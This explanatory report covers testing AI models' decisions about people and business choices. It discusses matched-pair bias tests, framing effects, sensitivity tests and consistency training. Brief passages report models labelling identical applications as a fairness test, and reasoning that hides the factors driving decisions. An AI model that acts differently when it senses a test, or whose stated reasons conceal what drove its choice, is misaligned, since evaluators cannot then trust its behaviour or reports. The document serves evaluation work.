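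Some agreement between firms is expected, because any competent firm would turn down an unsuitable applicant. But the models also departed from human ratings in similar ways. The correlation between two models' departures was about 0.65, even for models from different companies. This figure is somewhat inflated, since a mistake in a human rating shows up as the same departure in both models. To the extent that the models do share errors, an applicant whom one firm's model underrates will often be underrated by the next firm's model too, and the agreement will look like confirmation that the rating was correct.

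## Decisions about people: unequal treatment that survives rewording

To check whether a model treats applicants equally, a tester has to change the applicant, not just the wording. In a *matched-pair test*, the tester submits the same application twice, changing only one detail, such as the applicant's name, gender, age or ethnicity, and compares the decisions. Social scientists have long used this method to study employers. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) cites a well-known 2004 study in which Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés. Résumés with distinctively White names got 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names.

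The usual measure is the gap in favourable decisions:

gap = share of favourable decisions for group A − share for group B

Only pairs with different decisions affect the gap. Gao and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, a model from 2023, 24,024 pairs of applications that differed only in the name. It advanced only the White-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named applicant in 443, so

gap = (953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.1 percentage points
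flip rate = (953 + 443) / 24,024 = 5.8%

The flip rate counts changes in both directions, while the gap measures what is left after opposite changes cancel. Almost any edit changes some decisions. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) found that DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers to medical exam questions when the patient's gender was swapped, but also 14.1% when one sentence was paraphrased. The 14.9% is therefore not evidence that the model is especially sensitive to gender. But two edits with the same flip rate can affect the gap very differently, because flips from a paraphrase should help men about as often as women, while flips from a gender bias mostly favor one gender. The paper did find a one-way effect of gender in another task, inferring people's occupations from short biographies.

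### How a consistent model keeps its gap

Suppose a company has 1,000 applications and submits each one with a man's name and with a woman's name, in two wordings of the same question:

| | Approved, wording 1 | Approved, wording 2 | Decisions that differ between wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man's name | 600 | 600 | 10 |
| Woman's name | 500 | 500 | 10 |
| Gap | 10 points | 10 points | |

Rewording the question changes only 20 of 2,000 decisions, a flip rate of 1%. But under either wording, changing the name changes the decision on at least 100 of the 1,000 applications.

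A low flip rate even guarantees that an existing gap will persist. A group's approval rate cannot move by more than the group's flip rate, so

change in gap ≤ flip rate for men + flip rate for women

If the flip rate is 1% for each group, a 10-point gap between the groups under one wording must be between 8 and 12 points under the other. Rewording can therefore do less to reduce bias in a more consistent model.

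### Claude 2.0 under seven styles of prompt

An early Anthropic study, *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023), found this kind of persistence in Claude 2.0. The researchers used a language model to write templates for 70 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, grant parole or make a job offer. They filled in each template with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five racial or ethnic groups, which produced 9,450 prompts.

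They compared the probability p of a "yes" on a log-odds scale:

discrimination score = average of ln(p / (1 − p)) for a group − the same average for the comparison group

The comparison group was 60-year-old white men. A score of 0 means no difference from that group, and a score of +1 means another group would have a 73% chance of approval if the comparison group had a 50% chance. Tamkin and colleagues chose this scale because a gap in percentage points shrinks when nearly everyone gets approved. If the comparison group's chance were 95%, a score of +1 would put the other group's chance at only 98%.

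Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and non-white people, and disfavoured people over 60. The effects of race and non-binary gender were smaller when only a name suggested them.

The researchers then had a language model rewrite the prompts in six other styles: first person, formal bullet points, lists of pros and cons, a version with added emotional phrases, a sloppy version with typos and missing words, and a version with coded language such as "a clean-cut all-American type". The last was not a pure rewording, because the coded language hinted at a preference. The direction of discrimination was the same in every style, but the effects were larger for emotional prompts and smaller for formal bullet points.

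*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that five of the test set's 70 scenarios break the assumptions of the analysis. It also reports spelling errors, pronouns that change partway through a prompt, and text that varies with the person's group. Some of the measured discrimination may therefore be a response to these other differences.

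### The direction depends on the model and the task

Gao and colleagues ran their hiring test on 14 models. GPT-3.5 favoured White names by 2.1 percentage points and men's names by 1.9. None of the later models significantly favoured White names or men's names. Their race gaps ranged from about zero to 3.0 points in favour of Black names, and their gender gaps from about zero to 5.8 points in favour of women's names. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no significant race or gender gap.

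Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models, and suggest that changes in later training caused it. But GPT-3.5 was the only 2023 model they tested. Claude 2.0 came out the same year and already favoured women and non-white people, so the direction of the bias may depend as much on the developer as on the release date.

*Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (Rozado, 2026; first released in 2025) tested how 22 models chose between two CVs, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, for jobs in 70 occupations. Each pair appeared twice, with the names swapped the second time, so a model that ignored names would choose women half the time. The models chose women 56.9% of the time, and the preference was statistically significant for each of the 22. Women were favored in every occupation, though not significantly for carpenters. Adding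 a line that stated the candidate's gender raised the figure to 58.9%. The gap disappeared when Rozado replaced the names with neutral labels and balanced those labels between the sexes.

If a model picks the same CV both times, it chooses the man once and the woman once. Since women were chosen 56.9% of the time, the share of CV pairs in which the woman won both times was about 14 percentage points higher than the share in which the man did. In at least 14% of pairs, then, the woman won whichever CV carried her name.

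Rozado also had the models rate each CV on its own, from 1 to 10. Women's average ratings were negligibly higher, and no single model showed a significant difference. A company that tested only ratings would have missed the preference seen in the paired comparisons. The CVs in each pair had similar qualifications, so a preference too small to show up in a rating could still have decided a close comparison.

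Salary estimates can show the opposite bias. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) wrote 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six ethnic groups. Five older models estimated a salary for each version, both as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior personnel expert. The average estimate was 1.0% to 2.8% higher for men in all ten combinations of model and role. The gap remained under 48 different ways of running the analysis.

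These versions differed not only in names but also in descriptive words, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. When Keita and colleagues used the same descriptive words for both, a man's name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models in the recruiter role, but in only one of four in the expert role. Where this effect was detectable, it accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap.

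Both studies tested GPT-4o-mini. It chose women more often when picking between two CVs, but as a recruiter it estimated salaries $899 higher on average for the male versions. A company that tested it on only one of these tasks and assumed the other would show the same gap would have been wrong about the gap's direction.

### Position can hide a preference

The models in Rozado's study chose the first candidate in the prompt 63.5% of the time, so position had a larger effect than gender. Swapping the names between the CVs kept this from distorting the gender result.

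Position bias can reverse the apparent direction of discrimination when a test lists people in only one order. *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, on pairs of people with identical qualifications. The main test always listed the member of the historically advantaged group first. Running the opposite order as well showed that all six models favoured whoever came first when they had to pick one person. Averaged over both orders, the models leaned towards the disadvantaged group. A company that always listed men first could therefore conclude that a model favoured men when it favoured women.

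### Gaps that appear only in realistic prompts

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) began with a simple hiring prompt that told the model not to discriminate. The gaps between Black and White applicants and between women and men were close to zero, as in earlier studies. They then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. In some tests they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

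With these details, differences in interview rates reached 12 percentage points, even with the instructions against discrimination still in place. For the open model Mistral Small 24B, the gap grew from 2 points to 11. Every gap favoured Black applicants over White ones and women over men. Language about diversity in the company description does not seem to explain the gaps, which were about as large after Karvonen and Marks removed it from Meta's description.

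The gaps also depended on the combination of details. With Meta's description, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had race gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the models had to reason before answering, and returned when the prompt also included the top-10% rule.

Reading the models' reasoning did not reveal the bias. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the applicant's race or gender changed, but its reasoning never mentioned either.

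A matched-pair test measures the gap only in the context the tester chose. A hundred paraphrases of the simple prompt would not have revealed these gaps, because none would have included the company details or the top-10% rule.

Part of the reason may be how selective the model is. Suppose a name adds 0.5 to the log odds of an interview. The name would raise the share of applicants invited from 95% to 97% if the model invites almost everyone, but from 50% to 62% if it invites only half. The same preference could therefore look harmless in a test with easy standards and keep many people from getting an interview under stricter ones. The added details could also change the preference itself.

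Karvonen and Marks reduced the gaps by editing the models' internal activity. They found the patterns that distinguished Black from White applicants and women from men, and moved each one to the midpoint between the two groups. This kept the gaps in four open models below 2.5 points, even when the only clue to race was membership in a college's alumni network.

### Results for the newest models

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, on job applications, loans and medical triage. The models rated people one at a time, made yes-or-no decisions, and ranked four people together. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after a correction for the number of tests.

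The test could have missed small effects. On a five-point scale, Black-named applicants scored 0.047 points higher than White-named ones, which was not significant after the correction. An earlier study had found a penalty of 0.067 places for Asian names in another setting. Extra data ruled out a penalty of that size in rankings of job applicants, but the data could not rule it out for loans and triage. Being listed first improved rank by 0.11 places, an effect at least as large as any effect of ethnicity in the rankings.

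When the four applications were identical except for the names, the models always ranked them equal, and when asked what the request was for, they labelled it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore based their ranking results on groups of applications that also differed in quality. The models labelled only 2% of these groups a fairness test.

Two paraphrases of the instructions left the race gap almost unchanged. In a raw comparison, rewording appeared to reverse the gap, but only because Black and White names were on different applications in that part of the test. When the researchers compared the same applications, the change fell from 0.32 points to about 0.01.

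These results are encouraging, but the prompts were minimal and most of the models answered without reasoning. Karvonen and Marks also found almost no bias with simple prompts. *AgentFairBench* (2026) tested four models as agents and found an effect in only one of its three domains, hiring, where candidates with names suggesting White men received the lowest scores.

### Bias that changes with the frame

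A preference for one group may also depend on whether the decision helps or harms the person chosen. *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (Rozado, 2026), written for the Manhattan Institute, a US think tank, had 20 models choose between a man and a woman in 24 scenarios. When the outcome was good, such as a promotion or a mortgage, the models chose the woman 56.4% of the time. When it was bad, such as a layoff or an eviction, they chose the man only 51.3% of the time, less often than we would expect if they simply favoured women. The good and bad outcomes came from different scenarios, so this is not a pure framing effect.

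Lim, Kim and Whang (2026), in *DeFrame*, compared positive and negative versions of the same question. They define

framing disparity = bias under the positive frame − bias under the negative frame

For one test, they took the decisions about race and gender from the 2023 Anthropic study and reversed the final question, for example by asking whether to reject someone instead of whether to approve them. They then counted "no" as the favourable answer. The table shows some of the discrimination scores, where a positive number means that the model favoured the group over men:

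| Model | Group | Positive frame | Negative frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Women | +0.09 | −0.69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Non-binary people | +0.24 | +0.30 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Non-binary people | +0.22 | −0.25 |

For Qwen, women's odds of a favourable decision were about 9% higher than men's under the positive frame, but only half men's odds under the negative one. Gemma's scores for non-binary people under the two frames average about −0.02, so the average alone would show almost no bias. Gemma may just have been more inclined to say "yes" about non-binary people, whether the question was about approving or rejecting them. Llama's preference kept the same direction under both frames, so a test that only looked for a change in direction would have missed it.

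Whether positive or negative frames produced more bias depended on the task. On BBQ, a set of questions about stereotypes, bias was about twice as large on average under negative frames. In a test of open-ended answers, the models gave more harmful replies under positive frames. Lim and colleagues suggest that a positive description makes a harmful stereotype harder to recognise. Their main results cover eight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, but framing disparities remained in larger models of up to 72 billion.

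Their correction method, also called DeFrame, requires no further training. The model first answers the question and rewrites the question in the opposite frame. It then uses both versions to write a short guideline for a fair and consistent answer, and revises its first answer to follow it. This takes four calls to the model instead of one.

On BBQ, DeFrame cut average bias by 93% and framing disparity by 92%. But Lim and colleagues used only questions that do not contain enough information to answer, so "unknown" was always correct. A model that answered "unknown" to everything would have scored zero on both measures. The BBQ results therefore do not show whether the corrected models still use relevant evidence when a question provides it.

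Revision alone also produced much of the reduction in bias. For Llama 3.1 8B, the bias score on questions about disability fell from 7.0 to 1.5 when the model only revised its answer, and to 0.2 with the full method. Considering the opposite frame helped more with framing disparity, which fell from 3.4 points with revision and a guideline to 0.2 when the model also considered that frame.

### Which gaps count as bias

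Real groups of applicants can differ in ways that matter to a decision. Suppose 50 of 100 applicants in group A would repay a loan, but only 20 of 100 in group B. A model approves 80% of the people who would repay and 20% of those who would not, in both groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 50 | 32 |
| Approved and would repay | 40 | 16 |
| Share of approved applicants who would repay | 80% | 50% |

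The model makes both kinds of mistake at the same rate in each group, but the approval rates differ by 18 points and the figures in the bottom row by 30. A gap in the bottom row is unavoidable when the error rates are equal and the model approves some people who would not repay. Someone who wants equal outcomes would object to the approval gap, but someone who wants the same treatment for people with the same finances might not.

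Matched pairs resolve part of this dispute. The two applications in a pair are identical except for the applicant's group, so differences in the stated finances cannot explain a gap between their outcomes. If the model's decisions depended only on finances, the gap would be zero.

*JobFair* (2024) separates *statistical* bias, which shrinks when the model gets more information about the applicant, from *taste-based* bias, which does not. A tester can tell them apart by adding relevant facts and measuring the gap between groups again. Both are bias under a norm of equal treatment, because the applicant loses out for belonging to a group, even if group membership is evidence about something the application leaves out.

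Matched pairs can also miss unfairness in the criteria. If a model marks down everyone with a career break, it treats a man and a woman with the same break equally, but the rule may still exclude more women. To notice this, a company needs to compare outcomes across its real applicants.

A gap is sometimes appropriate, as when a patient's age or sex affects the right diagnosis. Predicting who is *likely* to get a job also differs from judging who *should* get it, because a prediction can be accurate without endorsing the employer's choice. In one example from Bhargava and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 predicted that an employer would pick the advantaged candidate, citing documented discrimination, but recommended the other candidate.

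A matched-pair test also cannot settle whether a model should be allowed to favour a disadvantaged group when qualifications are equal. Gao and colleagues consider a gap in either direction a failure of equal treatment. Bhargava and colleagues also aim for equal treatment, but note that supporters of affirmative action may think fairness requires such a preference.

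## Tests in which the answer should change

Paraphrases and matched pairs of applications are both *invariance tests*, in which the tester changes something irrelevant and expects the same decision. In a *sensitivity test*, the tester changes something relevant and expects a different decision. The newsvendor experiment with two costs was a sensitivity test, and GPT-4 failed it by barely changing its order when the cost of a unit tripled. A company could have noticed this failure without calculating the best order at either cost, because a shop should clearly order much less when each unsold unit loses it three times as much money.

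A model that approves every supplier passes all invariance tests but fails any sensitivity test in which the right decision changes. If the right answer is yes in one version and no in the other, a model that gives the same answer to both gets exactly one of them wrong. But passing both kinds of test doesn't prove that a model is right. A model that always chose the worse of two suppliers would keep its choice when the wording changed and switch when the facts changed. The tester therefore has to state in advance which way the decision should move.

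Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, adapted both kinds of test from software engineering for their CheckList method. Their "directional expectation" test requires the output to change in a stated way and, like an invariance test, doesn't need examples with known correct answers. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) does use known answers, for groups of very similar examples whose right answers can differ. A model gets credit for a group, called a contrast set, only if it is right on every example in it.

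### Which changes models respond to

Some models give the same answer whatever the facts. In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) had 28 models choose between New York hotels that differed in price, rating and other features. Five small models picked the hotel listed first 88% to 100% of the time. Changing the prices or swapping the hotels revealed this, whereas paraphrasing the request would not have. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) warns of a similar problem with longer answers, because a model that wrote the same generic text about every moral dilemma would count as perfectly invariant.

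Strong models can pass both kinds of test. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 50 difficult clinical cases, each with two medically reasonable options. Paraphrases changed fewer than 9% of decisions, not significantly more than the 3% that changed when the same prompt was rerun. Decisions changed far more often when the researchers reversed a morally important fact, for example by making the patient prefer the other treatment. The results show that the models used the facts, but because the cases have no single correct answer, they do not show whether the models weighed those facts well.

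A model can also respond to one relevant fact and largely ignore another. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026), four models decided whether to inspect safety evidence. Making the possible problem more severe moved 79% to 100% of the selected cases in the expected direction. Raising its stated likelihood to 70% changed 66% of decisions for Claude Opus 4.8, but only 9% to 30% for o3, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A company testing only severity would have concluded that all four models responded well to risk.

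### Three cases from the ChatGPT study

The 2025 study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in business settings included a sensitivity test of attitudes to risk. It used the safer and riskier inventory orders described earlier, which both earned $5,000 on average. Chen and colleagues then raised the riskier order's average to $5,250. They made the same change to a pair of lotteries, with amounts in single dollars instead of thousands.

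The models' choices barely changed. GPT-4 preferred the safer option before and after the change, for both the lottery and the inventory order. GPT-3.5 already chose the riskier lottery most of the time, so its choices could not shift much further in that direction. Chen and colleagues write that a rational decision-maker would be indifferent at first and then strongly prefer the riskier option. That is true of someone who only wants the highest average payoff, but a firm with thin reserves could still prefer the safer order, although this defence is much weaker when only a few dollars are at stake.

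A larger change in the payoffs would make the riskier order the better choice for even the most cautious buyer. If it earned $9,000 when demand was high and $4,600 when demand was low, it would beat the safer order's $5,500 and $4,500 in both cases.

Two other vignettes have problems that are visible in the appendix's wording but are not part of the paper's own analysis. The nurse-staffing version of the risk test replaces profits with costs:

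| | Many arrivals | Few arrivals | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer plan | $5,500 | $4,500 | $5,000 |
| Riskier plan, original | $9,000 | $1,000 | $5,000 |
| Riskier plan, changed | $9,500 | $1,000 | $5,250 |

The appendix describes the riskier option in the changed version as having the higher expected value. That would be an advantage if the amounts were profits, but they are costs, so the change made the riskier plan more expensive. A manager should therefore choose it less often, whereas in the lottery and inventory versions the change made the riskier option more attractive. GPT-3.5 did take less risk after the change (p = 0.045). Chen and colleagues treat this result as borderline, but it was the clearest shift in any of the six combinations of model and setting, and it was in the right direction. This reading assumes that their analysis counted plan A as the risky option, even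 though option B was the risky one in the other two settings.

The third case is a variation on a well-known medical problem. A disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and a test wrongly gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. If the test misses nobody who is ill, then among 100,000 people it would flag the 100 who are ill and 4,995 who are healthy. The chance that someone with a positive result is ill is therefore 100 / 5,095, or about 2%, though many people answer 95%.

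In the inventory version, 1 phone in 1,000 is defective, and when customers return one, "5% of the time, the phone is not actually damaged". Read literally, this means that 5% of *returned* phones work, so 95% are faulty. The problem would match the medical one if 5% of customers with *working* phones returned them. Chen and colleagues counted an answer of about 2% as correct, and GPT-4 gave that answer every time.

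GPT-4's perfect score on all three versions therefore looks less impressive. On the literal reading, the right answer changed from 2% to 95%, but GPT-4 still answered about 2%. A store that followed its answer would expect about 20 faulty phones in every 1,000 returns, when there would be 950. But the question is garbled, because it asks for the chance that a customer "returning a defective" phone actually has a defective one. GPT-4 may have sensibly guessed which textbook problem was intended. A fair sensitivity test would state both versions clearly and check that the model answers about 2% to one and 95% to the other.

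### Low-risk people and high-risk property

*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models protect people and animals that are not in danger. In one of its 285 prompts, a healthy Labrador is standing in five centimetres of water when an e-book reader falls in. The model must choose whether to lead the dog out or pick up the device first, leaving the other in the water for another minute. Nine models answered each prompt four times, with little or no reasoning.

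As a control, the researchers wrote ten prompts in which the person or animal was the one in danger. For example, a cat falls from a high balcony while a porcelain cup falls into a padded box. The table shows how often some of the models dealt with the person or animal first:

| | At low risk | At high risk | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 0% | 100% | 100 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 7% | 100% | 93 points |
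| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31% | 100% | 69 points |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 47% | 98% | 51 points |
| Jev | 79% | 100% | 21 points |

The right-hand column is a rough measure of sensitivity, because the two sets of prompts differ in size and content. A model that always put living things first would score 100% in the second column and 0 in the third. Jev comes closest to this, but it can compare outcomes. When a sturdy object replaced the person or animal, Jev always dealt with the fragile object first.

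Li and colleagues also paraphrased the prompts and tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.3 Flash, Kimi K3 and Jev on the 262 paraphrases that passed two automatic checks. The share of answers that put the person or animal first changed by −5.6 to +2.1 percentage points, and no change was statistically significant. But for Jev, the 95% confidence interval ran from −22 to +10 points, so a large effect is still possible.

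The models were fairly stable under rewording but still somewhat sensitive to outcomes. Their individual decisions were less stable than the averages. Across four runs of each original prompt, DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi each gave both answers to more than a third of the prompts.

Leading the dog out first is not necessarily a mistake. Li and colleagues say that their labels record which side faces more physical damage, not which choice is morally right, and someone may reasonably consider a danger the prompt doesn't mention. The human raters agreed perfectly partly because reviewers had screened the scenes, in part by whether they themselves would save the object first.

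A low score on a sensitivity test can mean that the model misjudged the facts or that it gave them little weight. To tell these apart, Li and colleagues took eight scenes in which models often chose the person or animal, and asked about each risk before requesting a decision. Jev rated the object's risk as low in 39 of 64 conversations and chose the person or animal in all 39. It rated the object's risk as high in the other 25 and chose the object in 23 of them, so its main problem was misjudging the risk. With reasoning on, Qwen3.5-27B always correctly identified the object as facing more damage, but still chose the person or animal 58% of the time.

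The researchers interrupted the reasoning of four models and inserted one sentence. Telling the models that people or animals come before property made them choose the person or animal 19 to 38 percentage points more often, while reminding them of the physical risks made them choose the object only 1 to 5 points more often. Letting models reason for longer helped some of them much more than the reminder did. GPT-5.6 Sol put the low-risk person or animal first in 31% of answers without reasoning but only 3% with the most reasoning, while Claude Sonnet 5 hardly changed.

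### How far one answer should move an investment

A model can also respond too strongly. In *Same Person, Different Advice*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) studied investment advice that depends on a question people answer unreliably. A US survey asked households in 2007 and 2009 which of four levels of financial risk they were willing to take. When the same person replied both times, 41% changed their answer.

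The researchers gave seven models from 2026 the details of 800 of these households and asked what share of their savings should be in stocks. Each household appeared once with its 2007 risk answer and once with its 2009 risk answer, while its age, education, income and wealth stayed the same. The recommended share changed by an average of 10 to 16 percentage points across all 800 households, depending on the model, and by 24 to 35 points among households whose answer had changed. Repeating the same prompt changed the recommendation by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. Three rewordings of the prompt altered the average change by at most 2.5 points, so the models reacted strongly to the risk answer under every wording.

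Ignoring the answer would be wrong, because advice should depend on how much risk the client wants to take. Following it completely would also be wrong, because some of the change is noise, such as a passing mood. Classical test theory gives a value in between. The correlation between the 2007 and 2009 answers was 0.47, so about 47% of the variation in answers reflects lasting differences between people and the other 53% is noise. The other facts about a household, such as age and income, already predict 21% of the variation. An adviser who knows those facts can learn only from the remaining 79%, of which 26 points are real attitude and 53 are noise. The right weight for a change in the answer is therefore

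weight = (0.47 − 0.21) / (1 − 0.21) = 0.33

GPT-6.1 Sol moved its recommendation by about 27 percentage points for each step on the four-answer scale. If that is the right response to a real change in attitude, it should move by only about 9 points when its only information is that the answer has changed.

Nobody knows how far a model's advice should move in response to a real change, so Bakshi and colleagues estimated it by telling the models that people almost always repeat their answer to the risk question. Five of the seven models responded to the answer about as strongly with or without this note, which suggests that they had already been treating it as almost free of noise. By this estimate, the seven models moved their advice 2.4 to 3.3 times as far as they should have.

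Some of the changes were probably real, because the 2008 financial crisis happened between the two surveys, and that would make the excess smaller. Even assuming a reliability of 0.8, which is higher than in any test of a single risk question that Bakshi and colleagues know of, six models moved 1.3 to 1.5 times as far as they should have, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 moved about the right amount.

A common way to test financial advisers is to invent clients and check that those more willing to take risks are advised to hold more stocks. A model that overreacts to stated risk tolerance would do very well on this test, even if it neglected other facts about the client. *One Size Fits None* (Ross and Lo, 2026) found that models' investment advice depended mainly on stated risk tolerance and failed to combine age, income, investment horizon and access to cash. The newer models in Bakshi and colleagues'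 study did use age in some cases. Among clients who rated their willingness to take risks at 10 out of 10, they recommended an average of 85% in stocks for those under 40 and 55% for those aged 60 or over. But for clients who gave a rating of 0, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash recommended no stocks, whatever the client's age or wealth.

Warning the models that the risk answer was unreliable reduced the movement, but it also raised the average share they advised clients who had refused any risk to put in stocks, from 4% to 22%. The increase would be a useful correction for a client who ticked the wrong box, but it overrides the choice of a client who meant it.

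Asking the client about the change worked much better. In a scripted test, each client's new answer was one step away from the old one. When the models gave advice without asking, the recommended share moved by 33.5 points on average. When they asked first and the client said the change was a mistake, it moved by only 1.9 points. If the client said the change was deliberate, it moved slightly more than when the models didn't ask. Real clients may reply less clearly than the scripted ones.

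### A test plan for one supplier choice

Suppose a company is choosing between two suppliers for a batch of parts. The cheap supplier charges $100,000 and has a 20% chance of delivering late. The punctual supplier charges $106,000 and has a 5% chance. A late delivery costs the company $60,000, and the prompt tells the model to minimise expected total cost:

cheap supplier: $100,000 + 0.20 × $60,000 = $112,000
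punctual supplier: $106,000 + 0.05 × $60,000 = $109,000

The punctual supplier is the right choice. In a separate conversation, the tester also asks for the highest price at which the punctual supplier would still be worth choosing. This is $112,000 − $3,000 = $109,000. The price shows how far the model's judgment moves, even when its choice stays the same. The tester then makes one change at a time:

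| Change | Right choice | Highest price | What a wrong response could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the same prompt again | punctual | $109,000 | chance variation |
| Paraphrase the prompt | punctual | $109,000 | dependence on wording |
| List the suppliers in reverse order | punctual | $109,000 | position bias |
| Give on-time rates (80% and 95%) instead of late rates | punctual | $109,000 | framing effect |
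| Exchange the company names but not the figures | punctual | $109,000 | preference for a brand or nationality |
| Add that the company has already spent $40,000 preparing to use the cheap supplier | punctual | $109,000 | sunk cost fallacy |
| Use the same figures for a clinic choosing a courier | punctual | $109,000 | dependence on domain context |
| Raise the punctual supplier's price to $112,000 | cheap | $109,000 | too little weight on price |
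| Cut the cost of a late delivery to $20,000 | cheap | $103,000 | fixed preference for punctuality |
| Cut the cheap supplier's late rate to 10% | cheap | $103,000 | neglect of probability |
| Exchange the two late rates | cheap | $91,000 | constant answer |
| Add one late delivery to the punctual supplier's record | punctual | $108,400 | overreaction to one event |

The last row assumes that the 5% comes from a record of 5 late deliveries in 100. One more late delivery makes the record 6 in 101, or 5.9%, so the highest price should fall by only about $560.

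A model that always chose the punctual supplier would be right in 8 of the 12 rows, so the tester should report separately the four rows in which the choice should switch. These rows need few runs, because a good model should switch its choice in almost every run. Showing that the other changes make no difference takes many more runs, especially if the model's choices vary from run to run.

Every version should run with the suppliers in both orders. Otherwise, a model that always picked the first supplier would get all four switches right if the cheap supplier came first. The test that exchanges names should also use more than one pair of companies. In Kireyev's hotel study, 11 of the 23 models that didn't choose by position preferred all five big hotel chains to similar independent hotels. The number fell to 7 after accounting for the neighbourhood.

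A tester can detect some biases only by comparing the price column with the correct prices. Suppose the highest price a model would accept is $2,000 too low in every row. The model would still choose the right supplier each time, and its price would move by the right amount after each change. But the company would wrongly reject the punctual supplier at $108,000.

If the company can't put a cost on late delivery, it can't calculate the highest price it should pay, but it can still check whether each change moves the model's answer in the expected direction. A higher price should normally make a supplier less attractive. But GPT-5.4 Nano tended to prefer hotels priced slightly above the cheapest range, perhaps because a very low price can be a sign of poor quality. The supplier prompt should therefore state that the parts are identical.

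The company should repeat the tests whenever it switches to a new model version. Chandak and colleagues reran their clinical cases with GPT-5.6 Sol and found that its usual recommendation differed from GPT-5.2's in 6 of 50 cases, although GPT-5.6 Sol was more consistent from run to run.

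## What training and prompting for consistency do to bias

A company whose model gives different answers to equivalent prompts can train the model to give them the same answer, or add a warning about bias to the prompt. Training usually makes the answers more consistent, but whether it also makes them more accurate depends largely on which answer the model gave most often before training.

A typical method has three steps. The model answers several variants of a case, usually more than once each. A program then gives each answer a reward, which is higher if the answer agrees with the others. Finally, the program adjusts the model so that answers with above-average rewards become more likely and the rest less likely. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm, scores each answer as

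advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a model is asked eight times whether to approve a supplier, and approves six times. Each answer gets a reward of 1 if it matches the majority and 0 if it doesn't, so the average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each approval then has an advantage of 0.58 and each rejection −1.73, so the update makes approval more likely regardless of whether the supplier is any good.

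### When the most common answer is wrong

Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question wrongly 60% of the time and rightly 40% of the time. Two runs agree 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. If training makes the model always give its majority answer, it will always agree with itself and always be wrong. The same training would have made the model right every time if its majority answer had been correct.

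He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, derive how this happens. A full round of training multiplies the odds of the majority answer by a fixed factor, which depends on how far the training lets the model move from its previous version. With a factor of 2, the example develops like this:

| Rounds of training | Agreement between two runs | Accuracy if the majority is wrong | Accuracy if the majority is right |
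|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52% | 40% | 60% |
| 1 | 63% | 25% | 75% |
| 2 | 76% | 14% | 86% |
| 3 | 86% | 8% | 92% |
| Limit | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Agreement rises at the same rate in both cases, so a company that tracked only agreement could not tell whether training was helping or harming.

The proof assumes that the majority answer stays the same throughout training, which is likely only with many samples. With few samples, the less common answer sometimes wins the vote, so early updates could push the model toward either answer.

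Training for consistency can raise average accuracy while making the model wrong every time on some cases. Suppose the model gives the same answer 60% of the time on each of ten cases, and that majority answer is right in seven of them. Training the model to always give its majority answer would raise average accuracy from 54% to 70%, but in the other three cases it would go from being right 40% of the time to never being right. Majority voting over many runs would also reach 70%, without changing the model.

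### Results of training without correct answers

*Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues, 2025) used this kind of majority answer as a training label. The model answered each question in 4 to 15 prompt formats. If more than half of the formats produced the same answer, training made that answer more likely in all of them. If no answer had a majority, the method skipped the question. A second part of the training focused on formats where the model was less confident or gave a different answer, and moved its outputs there closer to those in the formats where it gave the majority answer most confidently.

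Across 11 sets of questions, the method raised agreement between formats by an average of 11.6 percentage points for Qwen2.5-3B and 14.2 for Llama 3.2 3B. It also raised the average F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 100, by 8.9 and 8.0 points. Three of the results for Llama show how much the effect on accuracy varied:

| Task | Agreement before and after | F1 before and after |
|---|---|---|
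| Choosing the ending of a story | 80.7% → 96.1% | 65.0 → 94.2 |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | 80.9% → 98.9% | 52.2 → 66.8 |
| Deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | 59.5% → 65.1% | 35.4 → 29.8 |

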